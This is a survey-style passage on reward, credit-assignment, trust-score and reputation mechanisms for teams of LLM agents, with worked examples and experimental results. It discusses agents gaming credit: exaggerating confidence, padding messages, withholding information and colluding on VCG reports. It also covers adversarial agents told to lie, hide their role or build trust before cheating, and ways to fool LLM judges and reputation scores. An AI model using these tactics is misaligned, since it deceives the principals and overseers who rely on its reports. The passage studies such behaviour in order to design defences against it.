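Training does not always need individual credit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective reward and lets them learn their own division of labour. It cites experiments in the video game StarCraft in which agents that shared one set of weights and trained only on the team's reward did as well as agents trained with estimates of individual credit. Agents with one developer and one set of weights have no separate interests to protect, but they can still become lazy, contributing little to the team's work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for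 Reasoning* (2025) found this problem in teams of LLM agents and traced it to the formula a common training method uses to score multi-turn conversations. Its remedy includes a measure, inspired by the Shapley value, of each agent's influence.

### A reward rule that makes contributing pay

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, start from the public goods game and change the reward so that contributing becomes the equilibrium. In their method, MAC-SPGG, the agents work on a task one after another. Each sees either the previous agent's output or all the earlier outputs, and the last agent's output is the team's answer. Agent *i* receives

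Rᵢ = −costᵢ + (ρ/n)C − P·[C < B] + γ(cᵢ/B)C.

Here *C* is the quality score of the final answer, *B* is the score needed for success, and *cᵢ* is the score of the agent's own output. The first term is what the agent spends, the second is its equal share of the team's reward, and the third is a penalty *P* for every agent if the team fails. The last term is the new incentive, which rewards an agent more for better work of its own, especially if the team also does well. If *B* is 8, *C* is 10 and γ is 0.4, an agent that raises its own score from 4 to 8 gets 2 more from this term, even if the final answer stays the same.

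Liang and colleagues prove that if ρ, γ and *P* are large enough, the game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent would gain by departing at any point in the sequence. In this equilibrium, every agent contributes and the team succeeds. But the proof requires ρ/*n* to exceed every agent's cost of a further unit of quality. In the earlier public goods game, this would correspond to a return of more than 1 on each token, which would make giving worthwhile without any extra incentive. At least for the last agent, whose score is the team's score, this condition therefore removes much of the dilemma. Liang and colleagues say they do not aim to solve the public goods problem in general.

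They used the reward rule to train teams of three small models, each with at most 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without the rule on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Team and what each agent sees | MMLU, without | MMLU, with | GSM8K, without | GSM8K, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models, previous output | 72 | 78 | 79 | 93 |
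| Three different models, all outputs | 71 | 72 | 77 | 96 |
| Three Qwen models, previous output | 71 | 78 | 77 | 94 |
| Three Qwen models, all outputs | 68 | 80 | 74 | 95 |

The rule helped in every case. But a single Qwen model scored 89 percent on GSM8K when asked to reason step by step, which means much of the improvement there recovered accuracy the model had lost by working in a team. The order of the agents also mattered a great deal. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to between 61 and 72 percent when the weakest model came last. The results show that the rule is a useful training signal, but they don't show that it would restrain an agent that gains by holding back, because these models had no principals with competing interests.

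### The cost and noise of estimating contributions

An exact Shapley value requires the result of every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added agent. Counting the empty coalition, three agents form 8 coalitions, ten form 1,024, and twenty form more than a million. For LLM agents, each result may require running the whole task again. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measured the computation required on 50 medical questions, each answered by a team of three agents. It also compared the exact values with estimates that take less computation. An agreement of 1 means that a method ranked the agents in the same order as the exact values did.

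| Method | Model calls per question | Agreement on ranking | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every coalition | 95.9 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 54.8 | 0.58 | 15.1 |
| LLM judge reads the whole run | 13.7 | 0.48 | 12.9 |
| Tracing the statements behind the answer | 13.7 | 0.81 | 6.6 |

In the last method, from Jiang and colleagues, an LLM traces the answer back to the statements it depends on and the agents that supplied them. The test was also fairly easy, because the agents worked on separate parts of each question and did not affect each other. In most teams, removing an agent changes what the others read and write, so a rerun differs from the original for reasons unrelated to the missing agent's contribution.

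LLM judges are popular despite their errors. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) weights agents' answers by their contribution scores, and uses an LLM judge to assign those scores when calculating them exactly would require a query for every coalition of agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes one method in which an LLM reads the agents' conversation and assesses each agent's contribution, and another in which an LLM writes a program to calculate the credit.

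Sampling is another way to reduce the number of coalitions to test. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, simulated eight agents and averaged each agent's contribution over 3,000 random orders of joining. Every estimate was within 0.005 of the exact value. But the simulation could look up the value of any coalition without error, and sampling doesn't correct the errors of a judge that has to estimate those values.

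Eslami also tested, in simulations without LLMs, what such errors do when a system uses estimated contributions to choose its agents. The system keeps adding the agent with the largest marginal contribution, as long as that contribution exceeds the agent's cost. In 500 simulated tasks, this rule achieved 99.5 percent of the best possible utility with about two agents per task, while using all eight achieved only 38.8 percent. With noise about as large as the contributions themselves, the rule achieved 79.2 percent. Its result also fell, to as little as 66 percent, when some pairs of agents were worth much more together than apart. For example, if two agents cost 2 each and achieve 1 alone but 10 together, the rule picks neither, because the first one added would contribute less than it costs.

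### Gaming credit and paying for honest reports

Errors matter more if agents can influence them. Eslami defines an agent's utility as its credit minus its computing costs and its exposure to failure, with a weight on each. The platform's welfare is the quality of the work minus cost, delay and risk. Suppose an easy task brings an agent 3 in credit and costs it 1, while a hard one brings 5, costs 2 and carries a risk of blame that the agent counts as 2. The agent's utility is 2 for the easy task and 1 for the hard one, so it prefers the easy task even if the hard one is worth far more to the platform.

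Eslami lists other ways the two can diverge. An agent may exaggerate its confidence so that the platform selects it, send needless messages to look useful, delegate too much, or withhold information. Eslami predicts these behaviors from the incentives but does not test them in the simulation.

A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is the standard way to give agents an incentive to report honestly. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) describes three steps. Each agent reports how much it values every option, and the mechanism picks the option with the highest total reported value. Each agent then pays the loss its presence causes the others, which is the highest total value they could have had without it minus the total value they get from the chosen option.

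Suppose agents A, B and C must agree on a design for shared code. A values design X at 7, B and C value design Y at 4 and 2, and each values the other design at 0. X wins by 7 to 6. Without A, B and C would have had Y, worth 6 to them together, so A pays 6 and is left with 1. B and C pay nothing. If B instead claims that Y is worth 6 to it, Y wins by 8 to 7. Without B, A and C would have had a total of 7 from X, but they now have 2 from Y, so B pays the difference of 5 for a design worth 4 to it. In general, no agent can gain by misreporting its values, whatever the others report.

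VCG payments have known weaknesses even with perfect information. They do not generally sum to zero. In the example, the mechanism collects 6 that it cannot simply hand back without affecting what agents report. The payments also protect only against agents that lie alone. If B and C both claim that Y is worth 10, Y wins and neither pays anything, because either claim alone would have been enough. Agents with a private channel could easily arrange this, as Anthropic's sellers did with their minimum prices.

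Eslami argues that the guarantee of honesty may not hold for estimated credit. The guarantee requires that the mechanism finds the option with the highest total, that payments follow the formula exactly, and that agents value money in the same units as results. *IEMAS* (2026) uses VCG payments to match requests with LLM agents, and its proof relies on an algorithm that finds the exact best match. With noisy estimates of contribution, the chosen option may not be the best and the payments may be wrong, and Eslami leaves open whether any similar guarantee holds. VCG also lets an agent's report change which option wins, but not what the agent pays for a given option. A judge that reads the agents' own messages removes this separation, because an agent can raise its credit by describing its work more favourably.

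*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises a further objection, which would apply even if the estimates were exact. VCG assumes that each agent has one fixed set of values, but an LLM agent's preferences can depend on its prompt. The paper proves that for any payment scheme, some combination of prompts gives at least one agent a reason to misreport. The theorem does not show how common such combinations are, and an agent whose principal gives it one clear, stable goal may come close enough to meeting VCG's assumption.

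## Trust scores that change with an agent's record

Credit is what an agent has earned on one task, while a trust score carries its record over to later tasks. Most systems that keep trust scores run the same loop. After an agent acts, a judge (automatic tests, a person or another LLM) decides whether the outcome was good. The system then updates the agent's score and uses it to decide how much weight to give the agent's next answer, whether to send the agent a task, or what the agent may do without approval.

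### How fast to forget

A simple score is

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

The added numbers act as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a new agent starts at 0.5 and its first result can't move the score all the way to 0 or 1. After 20 successes the score is 21/22, or 0.95. If the agent then fails five times in a row, the score falls only to 21/27, or 0.78.

A trust score that weights all past trials equally is slow to reflect a change in the agent, such as its developer replacing the underlying model or an attacker altering its instructions. The system can react faster if it multiplies the counts of past successes and failures by a number below 1 before adding each new trial, so that older trials count for less.

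| Record so far | No forgetting | Multiplied by 0.9 | Multiplied by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 successes | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| then 1 failure | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| then 4 more failures | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| then 5 successes | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With a factor of 0.8, the record never holds more than five trials' worth of evidence, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5. The score therefore reacts quickly to a real change, but also to bad luck. Suppose a system sends tasks only to agents that score at least 0.75. The score of an agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time would drop below the threshold after every failure, about once in 20 tasks. It could not recover, because the system would send the agent no more tasks and so collect no new evidence about it.

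Forgetting also erases bad conduct. In the last row, five good results bring the score back from 0.38 to 0.70, which helps an agent that plans to cheat again. Without forgetting, the agent with 20 successes could fail six times in a row and still score 0.75. The right forgetting factor depends on how often agents change and on whether excluding a good agent does more harm than keeping a bad one.

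### Weighting answers by credibility

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* applies the loop to teams that answer questions together. Each agent has a credibility score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5. After each question, a judge gives the team's answer a reward *r* between −1 (misleading) and 1 (good), and each agent gets a contribution score for how much it shaped that answer, for better or worse. The update is

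new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × r),

where η, the learning rate, sets how far one question can move the score. With η = 0.1, an agent at 0.5 that supplied 40 percent of a wrong answer falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.04) = 0.48. If the answer had been right, the agent would have risen to 0.52.

Under this formula, every agent that contributed to a wrong answer loses credibility, including an honest one whose teammates overruled it. But in the two rounds for which the paper reports scores, the changes match a slightly different rule, which first subtracts the team's average contribution from each agent's. In one of those rounds, after the team gave a wrong answer, two agents with contributions of 0.40 lost about 2 percent of their scores, one at the team average of 0.20 kept the same score, and two with contributions of 0 gained about 2 percent. At that rate, an agent would have to mislead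 the team about 35 times before its score halved.

The main tests used teams of five small models, three of them told to slip subtle errors into their answers. The agents exchanged messages, and a coordinating LLM then wrote the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the coordinator did and did not see the credibility scores. The questions came from the GSM8K school mathematics test and the mathematics and statistics parts of MMLU.

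| Model | GSM8K, no scores | GSM8K, scores | MMLU, no scores | MMLU, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 65 | 75.5 | 17.5 | 43 |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3B) | 39.5 | 47.5 | 20.5 | 35.5 |
| Mistral (7B) | 6 | 12 | 12 | 21 |

The scores helped in every row, and in nearly all the other combinations of model, test and team layout. On MMLU, which offers four options per question, the coordinators without scores did worse than the 25 percent or so they would get by guessing. The adversaries were therefore succeeding, and the scores undid only part of the damage.

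A simple majority vote among the agents beat the credibility scores on GSM8K and came second to them on MMLU, which is surprising because most of the voters were adversaries. In the logs, adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer, either because the honest agents persuaded them or because they were hiding their role after misleading others. If the adversaries had never switched, voting would have done much worse, and credibility scoring might have too.

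The judge matters even more than the adversaries' behaviour. The tests in the table used GPT-4o mini as the judge, a stronger model than any of the agents. When LLaMA 3.2 replaced it, the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54 percent. The weaker judge sometimes misread its task and returned only two contribution scores for a team of five. GPT-4o mini also failed at judging code, often giving full marks to programs that did not work. On a sample of 50 coding problems, the team with credibility scores solved at most 16 percent, while a single agent that had not talked to the others solved 32 percent.

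A longer record does not correct for the judge's errors. Suppose a good agent succeeds 95 percent of the time and a bad one 30 percent, and the judge gets one verdict in five wrong. The measured success rates are then 77 and 38 percent. If the judge gets half its verdicts wrong, both measured rates are 50 percent, however many trials the system records. A better judge helps, but if it can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, it may be simpler to give it the task and do without the team. The paper itself raises this objection, which is weaker when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as with a program that comes with a full set of tests.

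### Adding other agents' testimony

A central judge is also a single point of failure. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design without a central judge. It borrows from ad hoc networks, in which devices pass messages to each other without a central router and may join, leave or misbehave at any time. Each agent keeps its own score for every other agent it deals with. When an agent passes work to another, it has an LLM check the result and records whether it was acceptable.

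The score estimates how likely the other agent is to misbehave, so a higher score is worse. It starts at 0.5, based on one imaginary good result and one imaginary bad one. Each new result multiplies all counts, including the imaginary ones, by 0.9. An agent stops sending work to any agent that scores 0.7 or more. If it relies only on its own observations, it shuts out a newcomer after two bad results, and an agent with 20 good results after 11 bad ones in a row.

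To learn faster, an agent can ask others for their counts of good and bad results. It accepts a report if it already trusts the witness or if the report is close enough to its own estimate. It measures closeness by dividing the gap between the two estimates by their combined uncertainty. Suppose an agent has counted 2 bad results and 8 good ones, and a witness reports 8 bad and 2 good. Their estimated rates of bad results are 0.2 and 0.8, about 3.5 standard deviations apart. If the agent had no evidence of its own, the same report would be about 1 standard deviation from its starting estimate of 0.5. With a limit of 2 standard deviations, the agent would reject the report in the first case and accept it in the second. The test is therefore weakest when an agent has little evidence of its own and most needs reports from others. It can also reject an honest witness who has noticed a change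 before anyone else.

Accepted reports count for less than first-hand evidence. If the discount is 0.1, a report of 8 bad results and 2 good ones adds 0.8 and 0.2 to the agent's own counts. One such report raises a newcomer's score from 0.5 to 0.6, but ten raise it to 0.75, which shuts the newcomer out. The discount limits the harm one liar can do, but not the harm from ten liars or one operator posing as ten witnesses.

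Li and colleagues tested the design on 153 MMLU questions with teams of five agents and told some of the agents to lie. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last row, the agents debate without a reputation system.

| Team | No liars | 1 liar | 2 liars | 3 liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 88.2 | 87.6 | 84.3 | 83.0 |
| Same design without reputation | 86.9 | 83.7 | 69.3 | 33.3 |
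| Debate | 85.0 | 78.4 | 62.1 | 30.7 |

Without the scores, the agents did not work out whom to ignore. In a team run by a central controller, corrupting only the controller reduced accuracy from 84.3 to 13.7 percent.

With three liars, the reputation system prevented them from doing harm, but the full design only matched a single honest model reasoning step by step, at 83.0 percent. The liars were also easy to catch because they lied from the start and didn't plan to earn trust first. Li and colleagues removed the reputation system only as a whole, so the results don't show how much the testimony added to first-hand checks. All the checks ran on the same LLM, so an error that this model tends to miss would get past every agent, and their testimony would then make the mistake look well supported.

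### What a trust score measures

Both designs so far try to measure whether an agent's work is any good. Other scores go by signs that are easier to check. Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025), in *Agoran*, describe a marketplace in which LLM agents negotiate over the capacity of a mobile network on behalf of the companies that use it. An optimiser produces three feasible ways of dividing the capacity, and each agent picks one and states its reason. Before the agent sends its message, a fixed formula works out a trust score:

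trust = 0.15 × satisfaction + 0.85 × coherence.

Satisfaction depends equally on whether the agent picked a valid offer, how well the offer fits the agent's own goal, and whether the agent agrees with the mediator's recommendation. Coherence is 80 percent numerical accuracy, 10 percent logical consistency and 10 percent quality of language. Overall, numerical accuracy makes up 68 percent of the trust score and agreement with the mediator makes up 5 percent.

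An agent that rejects the mediator's recommendation but is otherwise perfect scores 0.95. An agent that accepts the recommendation, but whose reason contains a single figure that is wrong by 60 percent, scores only 0.39 even with full marks for everything else. The formula deducts the error and a further penalty of 0.3, so this agent's numerical accuracy is 0.1.

This is a sensible filter for invented figures, but a poor guide to whether an agent will cooperate. An agent can hold out for the most selfish offer and still score well if it quotes the figures correctly. It can also score well on the language parts of the formula without reasoning well, because those parts reward technical terms, varied sentences and connecting words such as "because". In the logical consistency formula, connecting words can even cancel out a penalty for self-contradiction.

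The trust score can also rank agents differently from how people rank them. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 100 negotiations by GPT-4.1. Three human raters gave the trained model's negotiations 3.1 out of 5 and the untrained model's 1.8. On the trust score, also out of 5, the trained model got 2.05 and the untrained one 2.25. The trained model had full marks for satisfaction but got more facts wrong than the untrained one. The two rankings measure different things, so neither is wrong, but a system that chose its agents by trust score would pick the untrained model, which the raters liked less.

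The trust score is calculated afresh for each message, so it screens messages but doesn't track an agent's past behaviour. A separate judging agent is meant to give behaviour lasting consequences. It compares each message with known patterns of abuse, collusion and excessive demands. It lets harmless messages through, issues a warning for borderline ones, and penalises the sender of a malicious one by temporarily reducing that agent's influence. Agents that keep making constructive contributions earn credits, which increase their bargaining power.

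Chatzistefanidis and colleagues tested only the warnings. They gave some agents a toxic personality and measured how far each agent's proposals were from the emerging consensus. Toxic agents that received warnings ended up about 20 percent closer to the consensus than those that received none. But closeness to the consensus is a doubtful measure of good conduct, because an agent may have a good reason to keep disagreeing on its principal's behalf. The judging agent wrongly flagged 12 of 180 messages from agents that were merely disagreeable, compared with 1 of 180 from neutral ones. If these flags led to fines, agents could learn that objecting is risky.

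### Whether scores make honesty pay

An agent that knows about the score can optimise for it. Whether honesty is then its best strategy depends on how much future business a good score brings. *Ev-Trust* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off in a market where LLM agents buy and sell services. A seller can do good work, do poor work, commit fraud or refuse the job. Buyers choose the seller they trust most and pay more if their trust is above a threshold.

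Let *c* be the cost of good work, δ the expected penalty for fraud, *r* the payment to a trusted seller, and ΔΨ the amount by which a good record raises the chance that a buyer chooses the seller. The number α is the weight a seller gives to future business. Fraud costs almost nothing to produce, so a fraudulent seller keeps *r* − δ and an honest one keeps *r* − *c*. Honesty pays if the extra future business outweighs the difference:

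α × r × ΔΨ > c − δ.

Suppose the payment is 10, good work costs 4 and the expected penalty for fraud is 1. Fraud then brings in 9 and honest work 6. If a good record raises the chance of selection by 0.5, any seller with α above 0.6 does better by being honest. If buyers can barely tell good sellers from bad ones, and a good record raises that chance by only 0.1, α has to be above 3. Wang and colleagues prove that a market of honest agents is stable when sellers and buyers both do better by being honest. A few fraudulent newcomers would earn less than the others and die out. The proof is local, so it does not show that a market already full of fraud would become honest.

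The condition compares good work only with fraud. Poor work is harder to deter because a seller loses much less trust for it than for fraud. If poor work costs 2, it brings in 8, which is 2 more than good work. If good work raises the chance of selection by only 0.1 compared with poor work, α has to be above 2.

The simulation supports this. Wang and colleagues ran a market of 100 agents on GPT-5 Nano for 100 rounds and compared their method with three older ones. EigenTrust combines ratings across the whole network, BRS estimates reliability from good and bad outcomes, and ICFP uses payments to reward truthful feedback. The table shows what percentage of all interactions involved each kind of bad seller.

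| Method | Honest at first, then fraudulent | Poor work | Random quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ev-Trust | 9.5 | 14.2 | 10.5 | 34.2 |
| EigenTrust | 12.9 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 31.2 |
| BRS | 17.0 | 15.8 | 5.8 | 38.6 |
| ICFP | 23.0 | 11.8 | 11.3 | 46.1 |

Ev-Trust did best against fraud, but its buyers dealt with sellers of poor work more often than buyers did under EigenTrust or ICFP, and with bad sellers overall slightly more often than under EigenTrust. This may be because a buyer's trust rises if the reply is close in meaning to the request and meets its explicit conditions, and if it resembles the seller's earlier replies. A seller that always delivers relevant but mediocre work can do well on both counts.

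Ev-Trust was much better than the other methods at keeping out dishonest buyers, who gave good sellers bad ratings and bad sellers good ones. These buyers took part in 3.1 percent of interactions under Ev-Trust and between 10.9 and 30.4 percent under the others. Sellers in Ev-Trust rate buyers too, and can turn away those they distrust.

These results don't quite show that trust scores make strategic agents honest. Wang and colleagues assigned each agent a type and instructed the fraudulent sellers to build up trust and then cheat. Much of the fall in fraud therefore came from buyers avoiding these sellers. A stronger test would be to instruct agents only to maximise their income and see whether they choose to cheat.

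### Abused trust and newcomers

The fraudulent sellers in that simulation earned well at first, but their trust then collapsed, and occasional honest work was not enough to restore it. A more careful cheat could do better against a fixed threshold. If old tasks keep their full weight in the score and an agent needs 0.75 to get work, an agent with a long record can cheat on almost one task in four indefinitely. Because the simple score counts every task equally, an agent could also build trust by doing 20 jobs worth 1 each honestly, then cheat on one worth 50. A system could guard against this by capping the value of an agent's next job based on the value of the work it has already done well.

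Ev-Trust compares an agent's replies with its earlier ones to detect when the agent turns dishonest. A sudden change lowers trust in the agent even before anyone has confirmed a fraud. But an honest agent's replies also change when it gets a new kind of task, so the comparison can penalise agents for taking on varied work.

When buyers choose the most trusted agent, as they do in Ev-Trust, sellers have no margin within which they can cheat safely, but newcomers struggle to get started. Newcomers begin with a trust score of 0.5, below any established seller with a good record. The simulation removes agents that have been inactive for more than five rounds, so an honest newcomer could be removed before its first job.

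A single trust score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with no record scores 0.5, and so does one with 10 successes in 20 trials, though only the first might turn out to be excellent. Li and colleagues' agents keep the counts that would distinguish these two cases, but use only the average to decide which agents to exclude. A system that also used the counts could give unknown agents small, easily checked jobs and avoid agents known to be mediocre.

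If newcomers start at 0.5, an agent whose score has fallen to 0.38 gains by coming back under a new identity. Starting newcomers at 0.2, by assuming one imaginary success and four imaginary failures, would remove this incentive, but an honest newcomer would then need 11 successes in a row to reach 0.75, compared with 2 under the simple score. Li and colleagues suggest keeping scores from one session to the next, or setting the starting score according to the risks of an agent's role and tools.

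## Reputation and refusal to deal with defectors

A low trust score harms an agent only if others act on it, and the simplest way to do so is to stop dealing with that agent. Refusal is also the easiest penalty to impose, because it requires no authority and the refusing agent loses nothing if it can find a better partner. But that agent needs to know who has defected and have other partners available.

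Refusing to deal with defectors is part of reciprocity. In direct reciprocity, an agent helps those who have helped it, which works only if the same agents keep meeting. In indirect reciprocity, an agent helps those who have helped others, and third parties help it because of its own good record. This can work between strangers, but only if reputations spread among agents.

### When refusal deters

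In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, two cooperators get 2 each, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3, and two defectors get 1 each. Suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another one. An agent that cooperates throughout with cooperative partners can expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A defector gets 3 once. If everyone then refuses to deal with it, it gets nothing more, so cooperating is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) is at least 3, or δ is at least 1/3. If the others keep dealing with the defector but defect in return, it still gets 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ), and δ must be at least 1/2. With δ at 0.4, only refusal would deter the agent, because cooperating brings 3.33, while defecting brings 3 if the others refuse and 3.67 if they defect in return.

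Refusal works less well on an agent with good alternatives. If an excluded agent can earn *w* per round elsewhere, the threshold becomes 1/(3 − *w*). The threshold is 2/3 when *w* is 1.5, and refusal doesn't deter defection at all when *w* is 2.

The thresholds also hold only if everyone hears about the defection. Suppose instead that each later partner knows the agent's record with probability *q*. Partners who know it refuse to deal, and the agent exploits the rest, so an agent that always defects earns 3(1 − *q*) on average in each later round. Cooperating earns at least as much as always defecting if *q* × δ is at least 1/3. If half the partners know, δ has to be at least 2/3. If fewer than a third know, no value of δ is high enough.

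A known end date removes the deterrent. Agents have nothing to lose by defecting in the last round, so good conduct in the round before earns them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Gossip between strangers

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLM agents can spread the necessary information themselves. The agents play a donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. Agents alternate between the two roles. No pair meets twice, so direct reciprocity is impossible.

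Only the donor and the recipient see what the donor does. The recipient then broadcasts a message about it to the whole group, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism, and the message goes into a public log. When another agent later decides whether to help that donor, its LLM reads the log and the agent's memory of past encounters, and reasons about how to maximise the agent's long-term payoff.

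Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation if agents value a payoff in the next round at no less than *c*/*b* of the same payoff now, where *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit. This threshold is 1/2 for the coding agents that could tidy shared code at a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. Defecting in return has the same threshold, because an agent that withholds help from a defector is defecting in return. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, because no agent gains by being the first to help if nobody acts on the gossip.

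The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no set end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Zhu and colleagues class the last four as reasoning models. Without gossip, these models never helped. When the game had a known end, they mostly defected even with gossip, while some chat models went on cooperating although it didn't benefit them. The reasoning models therefore seem to have cooperated for the sake of their reputations. They also cooperated more when the researchers raised the value of future payoffs.

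Each average comes from five runs, and Qwen's results varied so much that some runs must have reached nearly full cooperation and others hardly any. The runs were also short. An agent that always cooperated made only four donations, so the results reflect what agents expected from a good reputation more than what they had learned from having one.

### Choosing partners by reputation

Zhu's agents could withhold help but had to accept whichever partner the game gave them. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes RepuNet, a system they built in which agents can also choose whom to meet. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner and rates the partner from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to form or keep a link, which marks the partner as one to deal with again. Each agent also keeps a rating of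 itself, based on how it thinks others see it.

An agent that is pleased or displeased with an encounter can gossip about it to a listener. The listener updates its rating of the agent being gossiped about and may cut its link to that agent. It can't form a new link from gossip alone, because agents link only to those they have met.

Ren and colleagues ran groups of 20 agents on GPT-4o mini in three settings. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, a trustee promised an investor a share of the proceeds and could then break the promise. The table gives the cooperation rate over the last five rounds, with parts of the system removed.

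| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no ratings | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points to a system that already had ratings. These agents could meet the same partners again and learn from experience, whereas Zhu's agents had no source of information besides gossip. In the energy setting, about 90 percent of the gossip was positive, so it recommended good partners more often than it warned of bad ones, which may also explain why it added so little.

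The two experiments also started with different populations. Zhu and colleagues gave every agent a self-interested goal, while Ren and colleagues made some agents prosocial, meaning that they put the group's welfare first. Without the reputation system, cooperation still fell to between 9 and 19 percent, so the prosocial agents didn't prevent collapse by themselves. But they may have supplied the good partners that made a good reputation worth having. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which public reputations did not produce cooperation from scratch among learning agents that were not LLMs. The experimenters had to add agents with fixed strategies or give the learners an extra internal reward. Zhu's results show that LLM agents can cooperate without either, at least when they can reason about the game from its description.

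Even so, reputation may not be the strongest mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues compared several and found that contracts and mediators were the most effective among capable models.

### Early donor games and the importance of a good start

An earlier experiment suggests that much depends on the opening moves. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had groups of 12 agents play a donor game over ten generations of 12 rounds each. Each agent began with 10 units, and recipients got double what the donor gave up. The richest half of each generation survived into the next, joined by six new agents that wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'.

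Vallinder and Hughes tested three models from 2024, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became steadily more cooperative on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and GPT-4o became less generous. In their example strategies from the last generation, GPT-4o's opened by donating 6 percent of the agent's resources and Claude's by donating 62 percent. *Strategy Evolution in Repeated Donation Games among Large Language Model*, by Horibe and Toyokawa, starts from this difference between models to study how strategies evolve.

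Cooperation took hold in only three of the five Claude runs. The first generation donated 50, 53 and 54 percent on average in those runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the two where cooperation failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group slides into defection if its early generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to locate that threshold, but the pattern fits the theory, in which cooperation and universal defection can both be stable.

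### When a justified refusal looks like defection

A system that records only whether an agent helped penalises agents for refusing defectors. Suppose a tenth of agents never help, and the rest help anyone who helped in the previous round. Each agent is asked for help once per round. After the first round, 10 percent have a bad record. In the second, a tenth of the cooperative agents are asked for help by one of these and refuse, which gives them a bad record too and raises the share to 19 percent. After seven rounds it is 52 percent, and it keeps rising towards 100 percent.

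The remedy is to judge the donor's action in light of the recipient's reputation, so that refusing to help a bad recipient leaves the donor's reputation good. The share in the example then stays at 10 percent. According to Vallinder and Hughes, eight norms can keep cooperation stable when reputations are either good or bad, and all eight both justify and require such refusals. While defectors are rare, agents that help everyone do just as well as agents that refuse bad recipients, so they can spread until defection becomes advantageous again.

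Vallinder and Hughes showed donors the recipient's last donation, the previous donation of the agent who had received it, and so on, up to three steps back. When they cut this record to one step, cooperation increased less among Claude agents, and Gemini's small gains disappeared. This is consistent with agents needing to know whom a recipient refused, though the longer record may also have helped by showing how generous the group was overall.

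Messages in ordinary language can carry the same context. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed what the numbers meant, and even then several models did worse. But their design has a weakness. The recipient is the witness, so when a donor rightly refuses a defector, the defector writes the report. The audience has to check the defector's record to see that the refusal was fair.

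Even a good norm fails if observers disagree about the recipient. If A knows that D is a defector and B does not, B will count A's refusal to deal with D as a defection. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) cites a theoretical result that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if observers' opinions are statistically independent. Gossip can bring opinions closer together. In Wu's simulations, which use reinforcement-learning agents rather than LLMs, agents average their opinions with those of other agents within a set distance. How far the information travelled affected cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma and in an apple-harvesting game. In the harvesting game, gossip also raised rewards and reduced overuse.

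Another approach lets observers revise their opinion of the recipient as well as the donor. Kobe University (2026) reports a model in which this brought people's judgements into agreement and made cooperation easier to sustain. In the example, A's refusal could lower B's opinion of D, presumably even if the refusal was unfair.

### False gossip

No authority can correct gossip. *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a single false statement can quickly reach much of a network. Its example is an agent that keeps exaggerating its workload so that others will not send it tasks.

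Averaging opinions limits the harm from a liar only if enough honest agents are within range. On Wu's scale from −1 to 1, if four honest agents rate someone at 1 and two liars say −1, the average is 0.33. If only one honest agent and both liars are in range, it is −0.33. Private or local gossip can therefore let a few dishonest neighbours distort an agent's reputation, but wider gossip spreads their lies to more agents.

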